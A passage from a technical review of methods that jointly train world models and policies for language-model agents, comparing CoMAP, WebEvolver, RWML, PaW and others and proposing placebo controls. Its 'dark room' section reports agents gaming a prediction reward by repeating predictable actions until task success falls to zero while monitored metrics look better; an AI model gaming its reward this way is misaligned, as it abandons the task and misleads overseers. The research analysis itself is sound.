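Suppose the world model predicts that clicking "Continue" will open a payment form, but the site rejects the booking because the passport number is missing. The builder can correct the model in three ways.

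| What changes | Correction after the rejected booking | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train the model on this click and its real result | It may also predict rejections on similar sites | Training can damage other predictions |
| Memory | Store the click and its result, and retrieve them before similar clicks | It works immediately, and people can read or delete the entry | Retrieval may miss the entry or find an outdated one |
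| Program or belief record | Add the rule `if passport is None: page = "error"`, or note that this booking has no passport number | The correction is explicit | The program or record may have no place for the new fact |

A program describes how the site works, so a new rule also helps with the next customer. Most of a belief record becomes useless when the session ends, because it mainly describes the hidden state of that session.

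### CoMAP, step by step

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights of both the world model and the policy, which start from the same small language model. In a warm-up stage, the policy imitates expert actions and the world model learns from real transitions. The policy also learns when to revise an action. To create training examples for this, *COMAP* restores the environment to an earlier state and continues once from the policy's draft action and once from the expert's. If the expert's action leads to a better result, the example trains the policy to revise its draft.

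The two models then learn together. If the order has gone through without a confirmation, one step might go like this:

1. The policy drafts an action, such as clicking "Continue" again.
2. The world model predicts the result, "A confirmation of a second purchase appears."
3. The policy reads this prediction, proposes "My bookings" instead, and estimates the probability that the draft needs revising.
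4. A gate chooses between the draft and the revision, and the agent executes the chosen action.
5. The page that really appears becomes a training example for the world model.

A second copy of the world model, called the teacher, helps with the last step. It sees the real next page, which the ordinary model, the student, has to predict. The student writes its prediction, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for each token of that text. If the student starts to write "A form asking for card details" but the real page is a list of bookings, the teacher should give "form" a low probability. The student's loss is

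$$L_{\text{WM}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D\big(q^T_j \,\|\, q^S_j\big)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary training on the real page. In the second, $q^S_j$ and $q^T_j$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $j$ of the student's $n$-token prediction, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The coefficient $\eta$ is 0.5. After each update, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's.

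The policy's loss has four terms:

$$L_\pi = L_{\text{expert}} + L_{\text{revise}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x_t)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{BCE}(p_t, y_t)\big].$$

The first two terms continue the warm-up training. In the third term, $x_t$ contains the history, the draft and the predicted result, and the target $a^*_t$ is the revised action if the gate accepted it and the draft otherwise. The last term is binary cross-entropy, which trains $p_t$, the estimated probability of needing a revision, to match a label $y_t$ of 1 or 0. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1 and 0.01.

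The gate in step 4 accepts a revision only if $p_t$ is above 0.5, the policy's confidence in the new action is above 0.6, and the new action differs from the draft. A second gate, used only in training, decides what the policy reads in step 3. If the student and teacher largely agree on what the action changes, the policy reads the student's prediction. Otherwise it reads the real result, which protects it from bad predictions early in training. But this gate seems to require executing the draft before deciding whether to revise it, so on a live airline site the second purchase would already have happened.

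CoMAP went through three rounds of joint training. The table compares it with the trained version of Imagine-then-Plan, the best baseline with a fixed world model. Figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, fixed model | Qwen3-4B, CoMAP | Qwen3-8B, fixed model | Qwen3-8B, CoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 67.2 | 71.5 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| ALFWorld, new settings | 48.5 | 70.7 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
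| ScienceWorld, familiar settings | 49.9 | 53.9 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| ScienceWorld, new settings | 43.2 | 49.2 | 55.3 | 57.0 |
| WebShop | 52.4 | 59.6 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| StableToolBench | 48.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| Average | 51.5 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 72.1 |

With the smaller model, one test accounts for over 40% of the average gain, and the mean gain on the other five tests is 5.9 points. With the larger model, CoMAP solved about 27 more of 1,035 tasks, a difference that could be partly due to chance.

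The effect on predictions is much larger. This table gives the F1 score on changed facts, averaged over the four environments.

| How the world model learned | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 26.7 | 32.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.9 | 57.3 |
| Training on transitions from the current policy | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| CoMAP, with the teacher | 85.4 | 90.3 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from using the current policy's own transitions, and the teacher adds another 6 to 9 points. The larger CoMAP model slightly outperforms GPT-5.4, which scored 89.1 with prompting alone. Predictions still get worse over a rollout. On ScienceWorld, the smaller model's score fell from 86.1 for one step to 32.4 for ten, and the agent's success rate fell from 51.6% to 24.8% when it looked ten steps ahead.

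Freezing the world model after the warm-up lowered its prediction accuracy on ALFWorld by 26.9% with the smaller model and 29.1% with the larger. Liu and colleagues don't report the effect on task success, so this result doesn't show how much the agent gained from the updates. Comparing CoMAP with Imagine-then-Plan doesn't show this either, because the two differ in too many other ways.

The paper also reports how often revisions did harm. In ALFWorld, 8% of the drafts that would have succeeded failed after the policy revised them. For WebShop, the reported rate of harmful revisions (9%) is higher than the rate of all unnecessary revisions (7%). This is impossible under the paper's definitions, so at least one figure must be wrong.

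### Alternating rounds on live websites

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebEvolver*, update the weights in separate rounds. An agent based on the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 attempted 1,516 requests on live websites, and the same language model judged which attempts had succeeded. *WebEvolver* trained a new policy and a world model on the successes, had the new policy attempt the requests again, and then trained both models on the enlarged collection.

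Without a world model, this process stopped improving the agent after the first round. On 473 requests from WebVoyager, the agent's success rate rose from 33.0% to 38.7% in that round, then was 38.2% and 38.7% after the next two. Fang and colleagues attribute such plateaus partly to declining exploration, as the policy keeps returning to familiar paths.

They then used the second version of the world model to simulate requests that the agent had failed on the real sites. Adding the successful simulated attempts to the first round's data raised the success rate to 42.5%, so the agent completed about 18 more requests than after the first round. Generating extra examples without a world model gave a success rate of 39.0%. The simulations ran for up to seven steps, but a judge's overall rating of the predicted pages fell from 73 out of 100 at the first step to about 45 from the third step on.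 Fang and colleagues argue that unrealistic pages can still provide useful variety.

The second round improved the world model, raising its overall rating from 43 to 52. But the policy trained on the simulated attempts only once, at the end, and the world model never learned from the final policy's sessions. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with attempts simulated by the first version of the world model, so it can't show whether updating the model helped the agent. Li and colleagues describe both WebEvolver and DynaWeb (the agent trained on mixed real and simulated rollouts) as co-evolution. They note that evidence beyond web agents is rare.

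### Memories and belief records

WorldEvolver, whose confidence filter hides unreliable predictions, leaves all weights unchanged and updates two memories instead. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because repeated weight updates take a lot of computation and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier knowledge. The first memory stores every real transition and retrieves the five whose actions share the most words with the current action. The second stores rules. When a prediction contradicts a fact in the real observation, a language model writes a rule to prevent the mistake. Later observations raise or lower the rule's score, and the world model receives only rules with a positive score.

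With Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), these memories raised exact-match accuracy from 3.6% to 52.9% on ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% on ScienceWorld. Most of the gain came from the stored transitions. Part of it must come from learning the games' exact wording, since word overlap on ALFWorld was already 35% without memory and rose to 77% with it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether knowledge from earlier tasks mattered, and found that it greatly improved prediction accuracy but barely improved success. Clearing both memories before each recorded session cut exact-match accuracy to 43.9% on ALFWorld and 20.7% on ScienceWorld. When the agent played the games itself, clearing them before each task lowered success by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The agent had five attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts, which probably reduced the effect of clearing them.

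In *CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025), the agent maintains a belief record with two parts. Ordinary code updates the first part after every action, listing the agent's location, what it carries and which objects it has found. After each subgoal, a language model checks what happened and rewrites the second part, which contains the plan, its progress and newly learned facts. The record mainly tracks the hidden state and doesn't predict the result of a proposed action. It also starts afresh with every task, so the updates can't accumulate over rounds.

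CoEx solved 93.3% of ALFWorld tasks. A simple agent that alternates reasoning and acting solved 61.9%, and WALL-E, which learns rules from earlier sessions, solved 95.0%. The evaluation did not include a version of CoEx with a frozen record, and CoEx also separates planning from acting, so the record's contribution is unknown.

One of its games shows how an error can enter the record. The agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin, but it failed to pick up the first bar, probably because it was already holding a soap bottle. The record then listed a possible restriction on that bar. The planner switched to the second bar, which the agent picked up after dropping the bottle. Because the task required two bars, the agent presumably had to return to the first one and discover the error. If one bar had been enough, the error could have stayed in the record.

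### Real experiments on the most promising suggestions

LM2LM updates a memory of experiment records, while reinforcement learning changes the proposer's weights. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, the system ran real experiments on 31, 38 and 31 of the current proposer's highest-rated suggestions, because training was about to reinforce them. Running every suggestion would be far too expensive, since by the paper's estimate a comparable training run with 25,600 real experiments would cost over $16 million.

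In one case, an update helped stop an error from spreading. The world model predicted a reward of 0.7 to 1.25 for a change to the amount of text used per training update in NanoChat, a family of small language models, but the real value was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat suggestions containing this change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the updated version, the first batch of experiments included seven such suggestions, five of which made the trained model worse, and the predicted reward then fell to −1.66. The share still peaked at 45% because the proposer took time to respond, but it fell to 8% by step 64.

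The paper compares three ways of using 200 real experiments, all starting with the same 100 records. The gain is the average improvement in how well the resulting models predict text, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Source of the other 100 records | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated suggestions, added during training | 17.1 |
| Random experiments, available from the start | 14.8 |
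| Random suggestions from the current proposer, added during training | 10.8 |

Before training, the proposer's suggestions made models worse by 7.9 on average. From that starting point, training with fixed records achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement that LM2LM achieved with updates.

Random selection missed the NanoChat problem in its first batch. It also added a misleading record of a change that happened to improve one OLMo model, another of the small language models. The proposer then used that change in more than half of its suggestions on the OLMo test tasks, where it made models worse on average. This one lucky result changed what the proposer learned, so comparing update methods requires several complete training runs.

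### How many rounds, and how much real data

| System | What changes | Updates | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMAP | Weights of world model and policy | Three joint rounds after warm-up | Expert actions and the agent's own transitions, from 1,483 to 3,119 training tasks per environment |
| WebEvolver | Weights of world model and policy | Two world-model rounds | Attempts at 1,516 live-web requests that the base model judged successful |
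| WorldEvolver | World model's memory | During play, after real actions | Up to five attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld and 90 ScienceWorld tasks |
| CoEx | Belief record | After every action and subgoal, within one attempt | Observations from that attempt only |
| LM2LM | World model's records and proposer's weights | Three record updates, or four in a longer run | 100 experiments at the start and 100 later, or 136 in the longer run |

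The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) also includes DreamGym, whose stored experience grows during training. The term "co-evolution" therefore covers anything from adding records to a memory to retraining two large models.

It isn't clear how often to update the world model. LM2LM keeps it fixed between updates, so all suggestions in that period are scored by the same standard. In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) also updates its world model rarely, using new attempts by the current policy. *Rollback* (2026) updates more often but trains only a small add-on to the weights each time. Rare updates give the policy more time to exploit an error in the world model, while frequent ones keep changing what the policy is learning from.

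### How the loop can fail

As the agent improves, its training data can become too narrow. Suppose the booking agent submits an incomplete form on 10% of its clicks in the first round, and each round halves that share. With 1,000 new clicks per round, the fifth round contains about six such mistakes. A world model trained only on the latest data may then predict that incomplete forms succeed, and the policy can exploit this error. WebEvolver is especially prone to this problem because it trains the world model on successful attempts, which rarely end in a rejected form. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a world model that showed a robot lifting and emptying a cup when the robot had failed to pick it up. The paper's procedure combines current successes and failures with older data in each round.

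Models that update their weights can also forget. In WebEvolver's first round, the overall success rate rose by almost six points, but success on the sports site ESPN fell from 50% to 34%, a drop of about seven of the 44 requests. The drop may be due to chance or to changes in the site, which was live. The training method may also affect forgetting. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found that policy training changed the weights much more if the model had first learned to predict observations by ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Larger changes could cause more forgetting, but they don't prove that it happens. A memory keeps its old entries, so it doesn't forget in this way.

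Models that start from the same weights may share blind spots, and WebEvolver used Llama 3.3 for the agent, the world model and the judge. About 33% of its first attempts succeeded by the final test's standard. If the judge accepted every real success and one failure in ten, about 17% of the examples it kept would be failures. More rounds wouldn't remove these failures, because the judge would keep accepting the same kinds. CoMAP's later rounds have a related weakness, because the policy learns from revisions that its own gate accepted, and this part of the loss doesn't appear to use the task's real outcome.

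An error can also prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Suppose one way of changing a booking succeeds 80% of the time, but the world model rates it at 50%. The agent prefers an alternative that the model correctly rates at 60%. The success rate the agent observes matches the model's prediction, so a perfect calibration score on the executed actions wouldn't reveal the mistake. The agent continues to get about 20 fewer successes per 100 attempts than it would with the first method. If the model had rated the first method at 95%, the agent would have tried it and discovered the error. A policy that always takes the highest-rated action therefore tends to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates.

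Fifty exploratory trials of the first method would estimate its success rate with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 5.7 \text{ percentage points}.$$

With 50 trials, an estimate near 80% would be about 3.5 standard errors above the alternative's 60%, enough to change the agent's preference. If the agent explores on 2% of its visits, collecting those trials takes 2,500 visits.

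The systems above mostly lack this kind of exploration. In the CoMAP example, the real page shows what "My bookings" does, but the prediction that stopped the second click remains untested. WorldEvolver makes a new prediction if the agent changes its action, so its rules also come only from actions the agent executed. LM2LM can't discover that a low-rated suggestion is good, because it runs only highly rated ones. A version that chose at random did worse overall, so reserving a small part of the real budget for exploration seems better than choosing everything at random.

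### A long-run test

Testing whether the two models improve each other requires at least four versions of the system, or arms, all starting from the same weights.

| Arm | World model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both frozen | Fixed | Fixed |
| Frozen policy | Updated | Fixed |
| Frozen model | Fixed | Updated |
| Joint updates | Updated | Updated |

The policy should use lookahead in every arm, so that a better world model can help even if the policy is frozen. If the success rates in the order of the table are $S_{00}$, $S_{10}$, $S_{01}$ and $S_{11}$, the benefit of updating the world model for a learning agent is $S_{11} - S_{01}$. The extra benefit of combining the two updates is

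$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}.$$

Suppose the rates are 40%, 44%, 50% and 60%. Updating the world model adds 4 points when the policy is frozen and 10 when the policy is also being trained, so $I$ is 6 points. If $I$ were zero, both updates might still help, but neither would make the other more useful. A fifth arm should train the policy on the same real data without a world model, to test whether having a world model helps.

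Every learning arm should get the same number of real steps per round, including any used for checking predictions or exploring. Otherwise, joint updates might perform better only because they use more real data. The test should run for at least ten rounds, because damage can appear late. In LM2LM's fixed-record version, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply only after step 64 of 128. One round should include a software update.

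After each round, the tester should repeat the tasks from all earlier rounds. If $R_{i,j}$ is the success rate on round $j$'s tasks after round $i$, average forgetting is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\big(R_{j,j} - R_{i,j}\big).$$

The tester should calculate the same measure for prediction accuracy and keep these repeated tests out of training. The arm in which both the model and the agent are frozen shows whether the old tasks have become harder because the sites have changed.

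The results could also be used to decide which updates to keep. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that existing loops retrain the world model by a fixed procedure. It suggests keeping a new version only if the policy trained in it does better on later real tasks. If the test is small, chance would often determine which versions are kept.

Published runs fall well short of this test. LM2LM comes closest, with a fixed-record version, equal numbers of real experiments and a comparison on identical suggestions. However, it updates its records only three or four times and never updates them while keeping the proposer frozen. CoMAP gives its trained baselines the same amount of data, but it stops after three rounds and reports its frozen-model result only for predictions. WebEvolver repeats the same 473 requests after each round but has no frozen world model. WorldEvolver never updates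 the policy, and CoEx discards its record after one task. None separately reports how well the agent still performs on each earlier round's tasks.

Training compute wouldn't be a serious obstacle in ALFWorld. CoMAP's three rounds with the 8-billion-parameter model took 17.9 GPU-hours, after a warm-up of 19.8 GPU-hours. At that rate, running the table's three learning arms for 20 rounds and repeating the whole experiment three times would take about 780 GPU-hours, or roughly eight days on the four GPUs that Liu and colleagues used, plus testing time.

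## Testing whether learning to predict makes the agent act better

The remaining use of prediction is as a training task for the policy itself. For example, a booking agent that has learned that clicking "Continue" can charge a saved card might check the payment settings before clicking it.

Training an agent to predict what its actions will do also gives it practice at reading pages, reasoning before it answers and following a required format. Any of these could raise its success rate even if it learned nothing about the effects of its actions, so the training needs placebo controls, just as predictions used at decision time do.

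### Prediction as a reward

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* presents RWML, which rewards the policy for accurate predictions before it learns from task success. It has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times. Every step becomes an example containing the history, the action and the observation that followed.
2. A separately trained model tries to predict each result. RWML discards nine-tenths of the easiest examples, which make up about 30% of the data.
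3. The agent reasons about each remaining example and writes a predicted observation. Reinforcement learning favours the predictions that earn a reward.
4. The agent then trains on task success in the ordinary way.

The reward depends on meaning rather than exact wording:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{o}_{t+1}), E(o_{t+1})\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

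Here $E$ is an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.2 on ALFWorld. Embedding similarity can stay high when a single field is wrong, so RWML rewards word overlap instead for the output of software tools.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. In τ²-Bench, the agent handles customer-service requests using software tools, and a language model plays the customer. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench.

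| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Prediction by ordinary fine-tuning | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Prediction by RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task success only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then task success | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples made the agent worse on both tests. The fine-tuned agent learned to predict without reasoning first, which may have damaged its ability to reason before acting. RWML's most useful result is the gain that remains after training on task success, which is 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench.

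The paper attributes the improvement to the agent learning how the environment works and so wasting fewer actions. After RWML, the share of invalid or inefficient actions on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 39%, and that of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench fell from 25% to 9%. The ALFWorld agent also kept more of its general knowledge, losing 2.4 points on a broad knowledge test after RWML, compared with 10.1 after fine-tuning. Weaker models benefited less, and Qwen2.5-7B struggled to turn what it had learned into better decisions on τ²-Bench.

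To rule out other explanations, the experimenters trained a control model that was rewarded only for using the right format. It scored 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, barely better than no training. But once every answer to an example has the right format, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The control may therefore have stopped learning early, while RWML's updates continued.

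### Prediction as an extra loss

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds prediction to the reinforcement learning itself. Its method, PaW, takes its prediction targets from the agent's own practice attempts, so it needs no extra interaction. At each update, PaW trains the agent's actions with ordinary reinforcement learning. It also trains the same weights to predict the observations that followed the 75% of steps at which the agent was least sure what to do.

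The usual loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which pushes hardest on the tokens the model finds least likely. On a shopping page, many of those belong to product codes that nobody could predict. PaW uses $1 - p$ instead. The two losses change the model's score for the token in proportion to

$$1 - p \quad \text{(usual loss)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(1-p) \quad \text{(PaW)},$$

so PaW almost ignores tokens with $p$ near zero. It also skips tokens with $p$ above 0.2, which it treats as learned. The weight of the prediction loss is one minus the agent's average reward on the task, as a share of the maximum, so prediction counts for less as the agent improves.

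With Qwen2.5-1.5B, PaW raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, averaged over three training runs. With the 7B version, the gains were 3.0 and 4.0 points. Training took about 2% more time and memory. Llama 3.2 3B gained the most, rising from 4.0% to 62.2% on WebShop. Lu and colleagues explain that nearly all of its attempts had been failing, so reinforcement learning had no successes to build on, and that predicting observations gave the model something to learn until the first successes appeared.

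They also ran placebo controls with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Extra loss | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| True observations | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| Observations shuffled between actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 69.8 | 60.8 |
| True observations, with the usual loss | 68.5 | 57.2 |

Training with true observations beat training with shuffled ones by 5.7 points on ALFWorld and 7.4 on WebShop, more than the typical spread of about 3 to 5 points between training runs. This is good evidence that correct content helped. The random-token control is a much weaker test because it is almost the same as having no extra loss. If the model gives a random token a probability of 0.0001, PaW's loss trains the model on that token about 10,000 times less strongly than the usual loss would.

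### Mismatched targets and coin flips

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, audited RWML-style reward-based training. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 recorded ALFWorld steps. The first was rewarded for matching the true next observation. The second was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different step, so its targets looked right but were the wrong consequences. The third was rewarded by coin flip. The prompt, the number of updates and the other training settings were the same for all three.

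Each agent then had 64 attempts at every task, with and without a list of the actions the game would accept. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Prediction accuracy | Success, one attempt, with list | Solved in 64 attempts, with list | Success, one attempt, no list | Solved in 64 attempts, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| True targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
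| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

When the agent was given a list of actions, training on true targets raised single-attempt success by 26 points. Training on mismatched targets raised it by 23 points, even though it made the agent much worse at prediction, and training on coin flips raised it by 19. Without the list, the agent trained on true targets did worse than those trained on mismatched targets or coin flips. It was the best at predicting what actions do, but 65% of its own actions failed to execute, compared with 50% for the agent trained on mismatched targets.

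Che and colleagues attribute the shared gains to changes in how the agents choose actions. All the trained agents more often compared alternatives, revised their decisions, and referred to objects they had already seen. With listed actions, the three agents in the table spent 2% to 3% of their steps repeating earlier cycles, compared with 25% for the untrained agent. The untrained agent also failed to execute 63% of its actions, so it could improve a lot without learning anything about household objects.

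Coin-flip rewards favour no answer on average, so it is less clear why they produce these changes. The cause may be a small bonus for varied output, which the training included under every reward. To test this, Che and colleagues could have given every answer the same reward, which would keep the bonus but remove the random updates, but they did not run that version.

Correct content made a larger difference in another control. The experimenters scored several predictions for each example, then shuffled the scores among them. This kept the mix of rewards but broke the link between each prediction and its score. Shuffling lowered single-attempt success with listed actions from 37.3% to 28.4% when the scores came from true targets, and from 34.6% to 31.7% when they came from mismatched targets. Depending on the control, true targets therefore account for about 3 to 9 of the 26 points gained.

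The pattern was similar for distillation, in which the agent learns from a teacher's token probabilities, as the world model does in CoMAP. The teacher saw either the true next observation or a mismatched one. Prediction accuracy was 59.1% with true observations and 43.8% with mismatched ones. Success rates differed less, at 29.3% and 26.7% with listed actions, and 4.8% and 4.9% without the list. This experiment tests only one part of CoMAP, with a fixed teacher and no joint updates.

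The other environments provide less evidence. On ScienceWorld, prediction accuracy ranged from 10% to 72%, but every agent succeeded on less than 2% of single attempts. On VisualWebArena, an agent trained with coin flips solved 80 of 201 tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 70 for the untrained agent. Its single-attempt success rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, and there was no version trained with true targets to compare it with.

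The audit has two important gaps. Che and colleagues seem to have trained each version only once, so the 64 attempts measure each agent's score precisely but don't show how much it would vary between training runs. They also stopped before RWML's second stage, which trains on task success. Coin flips might substitute well for the first stage and still fail to reproduce the 6.9-point gain after the second.

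### The dark room

RWML's agent predicts the results of actions that are already on record. But an agent rewarded for correct predictions while it acts can earn more by choosing actions with predictable results. A booking agent, for example, could keep reloading the same page. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this kind of failure in ALFWorld. The title refers to a puzzle for theories in which the brain tries to avoid surprise: why don't people stay in a dark room where nothing happens?

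At each step, Wang's agent chose an action and predicted three features of the next observation: its location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of the container in front of it. A program scored the prediction as $\Phi_t$, between 0 and 1, and the agent received a bonus of

$$0.1\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}).$$

These bonuses total at most 0.1 over a whole game, while completing the task earns 10, so they seem too small to distract the agent from the task.

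The success rate of Qwen3 agents fell to zero at all three sizes. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent was at zero by update 30. The 4-billion-parameter agent reached 34% after 25 updates and fell to zero by update 85, and the 8-billion-parameter agent peaked at 41% and fell to zero by update 65. By the end, their predictions were always right, but every game ran to the 50-step limit. The smallest agent visited 1.25 places per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous one. It also made fewer invalid actions than the healthy agent, so someone monitoring only prediction accuracy and valid actions would have seen steady improvement.

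Group normalisation causes this. The algorithm, like the one used to train Code2World, subtracts a group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the result for groups of four attempts at the same task.

| Group | Rewards | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, small bonuses | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| All fail, bonuses ten times larger | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
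| One succeeds, small bonuses | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 10.04 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The bonuses hardly matter when one of the four attempts succeeds, but when all four fail, they are the only difference between the attempts, and normalisation enlarges that difference to full size. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because the division in the normalisation cancels the reduction. Wang's software normalises individual steps rather than whole attempts, but the same cancellation occurs, and agents collapsed with bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The problem also reinforces itself, because as the agent fails more often, more groups contain only failures and the bonus controls more of the training.

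Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. In a test of 140 games, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with this change and the prediction reward completed 52.9%. It completed 57.9% when trained with the change alone, so the prediction reward still didn't help. When Wang made the change after an agent had collapsed, the agent didn't recover in 50 further updates. Three other algorithms that don't divide by a group's standard deviation also avoided the collapse.

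RWML also uses group normalisation, but it probably avoids this failure because the agent can't choose easier situations to predict. Another difference, as Wang points out, is that RWML rewards the accuracy of each prediction rather than the change in accuracy from one step to the next.

### Placebo losses and the larger model

Wang also used the same three-feature predictions as an extra loss, without changing the reward. The table gives the percentage of 140 ALFWorld games completed for each training run. Each row lists the runs in the same order, so the first figures in a column are directly comparable.

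| Extra training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 | 45.0 |
| Second pass over the same data | 48.6 | not tested |
| True targets | 68.6, 57.9, 52.1 | 0.0, 85.0, 0.0 |
| Shuffled targets | 81.4, 67.9 | 79.3 |
| Random words in the right format | 87.1 | not tested |
| Random words without the format | 67.9 | not tested |

With the smaller model, true targets raised average success by 15 points, but shuffled targets did better than true ones in both runs that allow a comparison, and random words in the right format did best. Wang concludes that the extra training works as a regulariser, a general stabilising influence, and that the content of the predictions contributes nothing. A third run with shuffled targets weakens this conclusion a little, because it scored 48.9% in a smaller test during training, about the same as the runs with no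 extra loss.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, one run with true targets gave the study's best result for correct predictions, and the other two collapsed. (The third figure in that row also comes from the smaller tests.) One of the failed runs had reached 72% before it collapsed. Halving the weight of the extra loss fixed the other, which then scored 65.1% in the smaller tests. The single run with shuffled targets did not collapse, but this is weak evidence that shuffled targets are safer. If they also caused collapse two-thirds of the time, a single run would still avoid it a third of the time.

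On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 60.0% of tasks when trained without the extra loss. When trained with the extra loss on true targets, it completed 63.0% in one run and 46.0% in another. So the gain on ALFWorld doesn't carry over reliably, even to another simple environment.

Wang's results conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose placebos gained little or nothing. This may be partly because Wang used the usual loss, which makes large updates on random words, while PaW's loss makes very small ones. But the loss can't fully explain the conflict, because Lu and colleagues' agents did worse than plain reinforcement learning when trained with the usual loss on true observations. Wang's agents trained on a quarter of the usual number of attempts and started from a lower baseline, so general practice had more room to help. They also learned to write three short features,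 while PaW's agents learned to predict whole pages.

The experiments suggest that correct predictions can help an agent act, but that much of a reported gain may come from the training around them. The main evidence that correct content helps is PaW's shuffled control and single-attempt success in ALFWorld with listed actions. Single-attempt success also matters most for a booking agent. All the placebo tests used Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly in text games. A larger model that already avoids loops and invalid actions would gain less from general practice, so correct content might account for a larger share of any remaining gain.

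### Controls for a new claim

An experimenter who reports that learning to predict improved an agent should train it again under several other conditions.

| Condition | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Mismatched targets, taken from other steps | Practice at reading and writing observations |
| Coin-flip rewards, for reward-based methods | Updates that carry no information |
| The same reward for every answer | Side effects such as a bonus for varied output |
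| Random words, for an extra loss | Learning to write any given text |
| The new prompt without prediction training | The change in instructions |
| Extra training on task success, with equal computing time and real steps | More practice at the task |

As in tests of lookahead, the main result should be the difference in task performance between agents trained on true targets and agents trained on the best placebo. The random-word condition needs a loss that responds to unlikely tokens, or it will look like no training. Experimenters should measure prediction accuracy in every condition to confirm that the placebos taught the agent less about the environment. If the method ends with training on task success, every version should go through that stage before the comparison.

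The experimenter should test agents both with and without a list of valid actions, since providing the list reversed the ranking in Che and colleagues' audit. If the agent earns prediction rewards while acting, the experimenter should also track how many different pages it visits and how often it repeats itself. In Wang's study, the collapse was visible in those figures while prediction accuracy looked perfect.

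Each condition also needs several training runs. The formula for unpaired episodes gives a rough estimate of how many, with the variance between runs in place of $p(1-p)$. Wang's three 4-billion-parameter runs with true targets had a standard deviation of 8.4 points. With that much variation, three runs per condition are enough to detect a difference of about 20 points, but detecting a 5-point difference requires about 44. If the standard deviation were 4 points, closer to that of Lu and colleagues' runs, ten runs would be enough to detect a 5-point difference.
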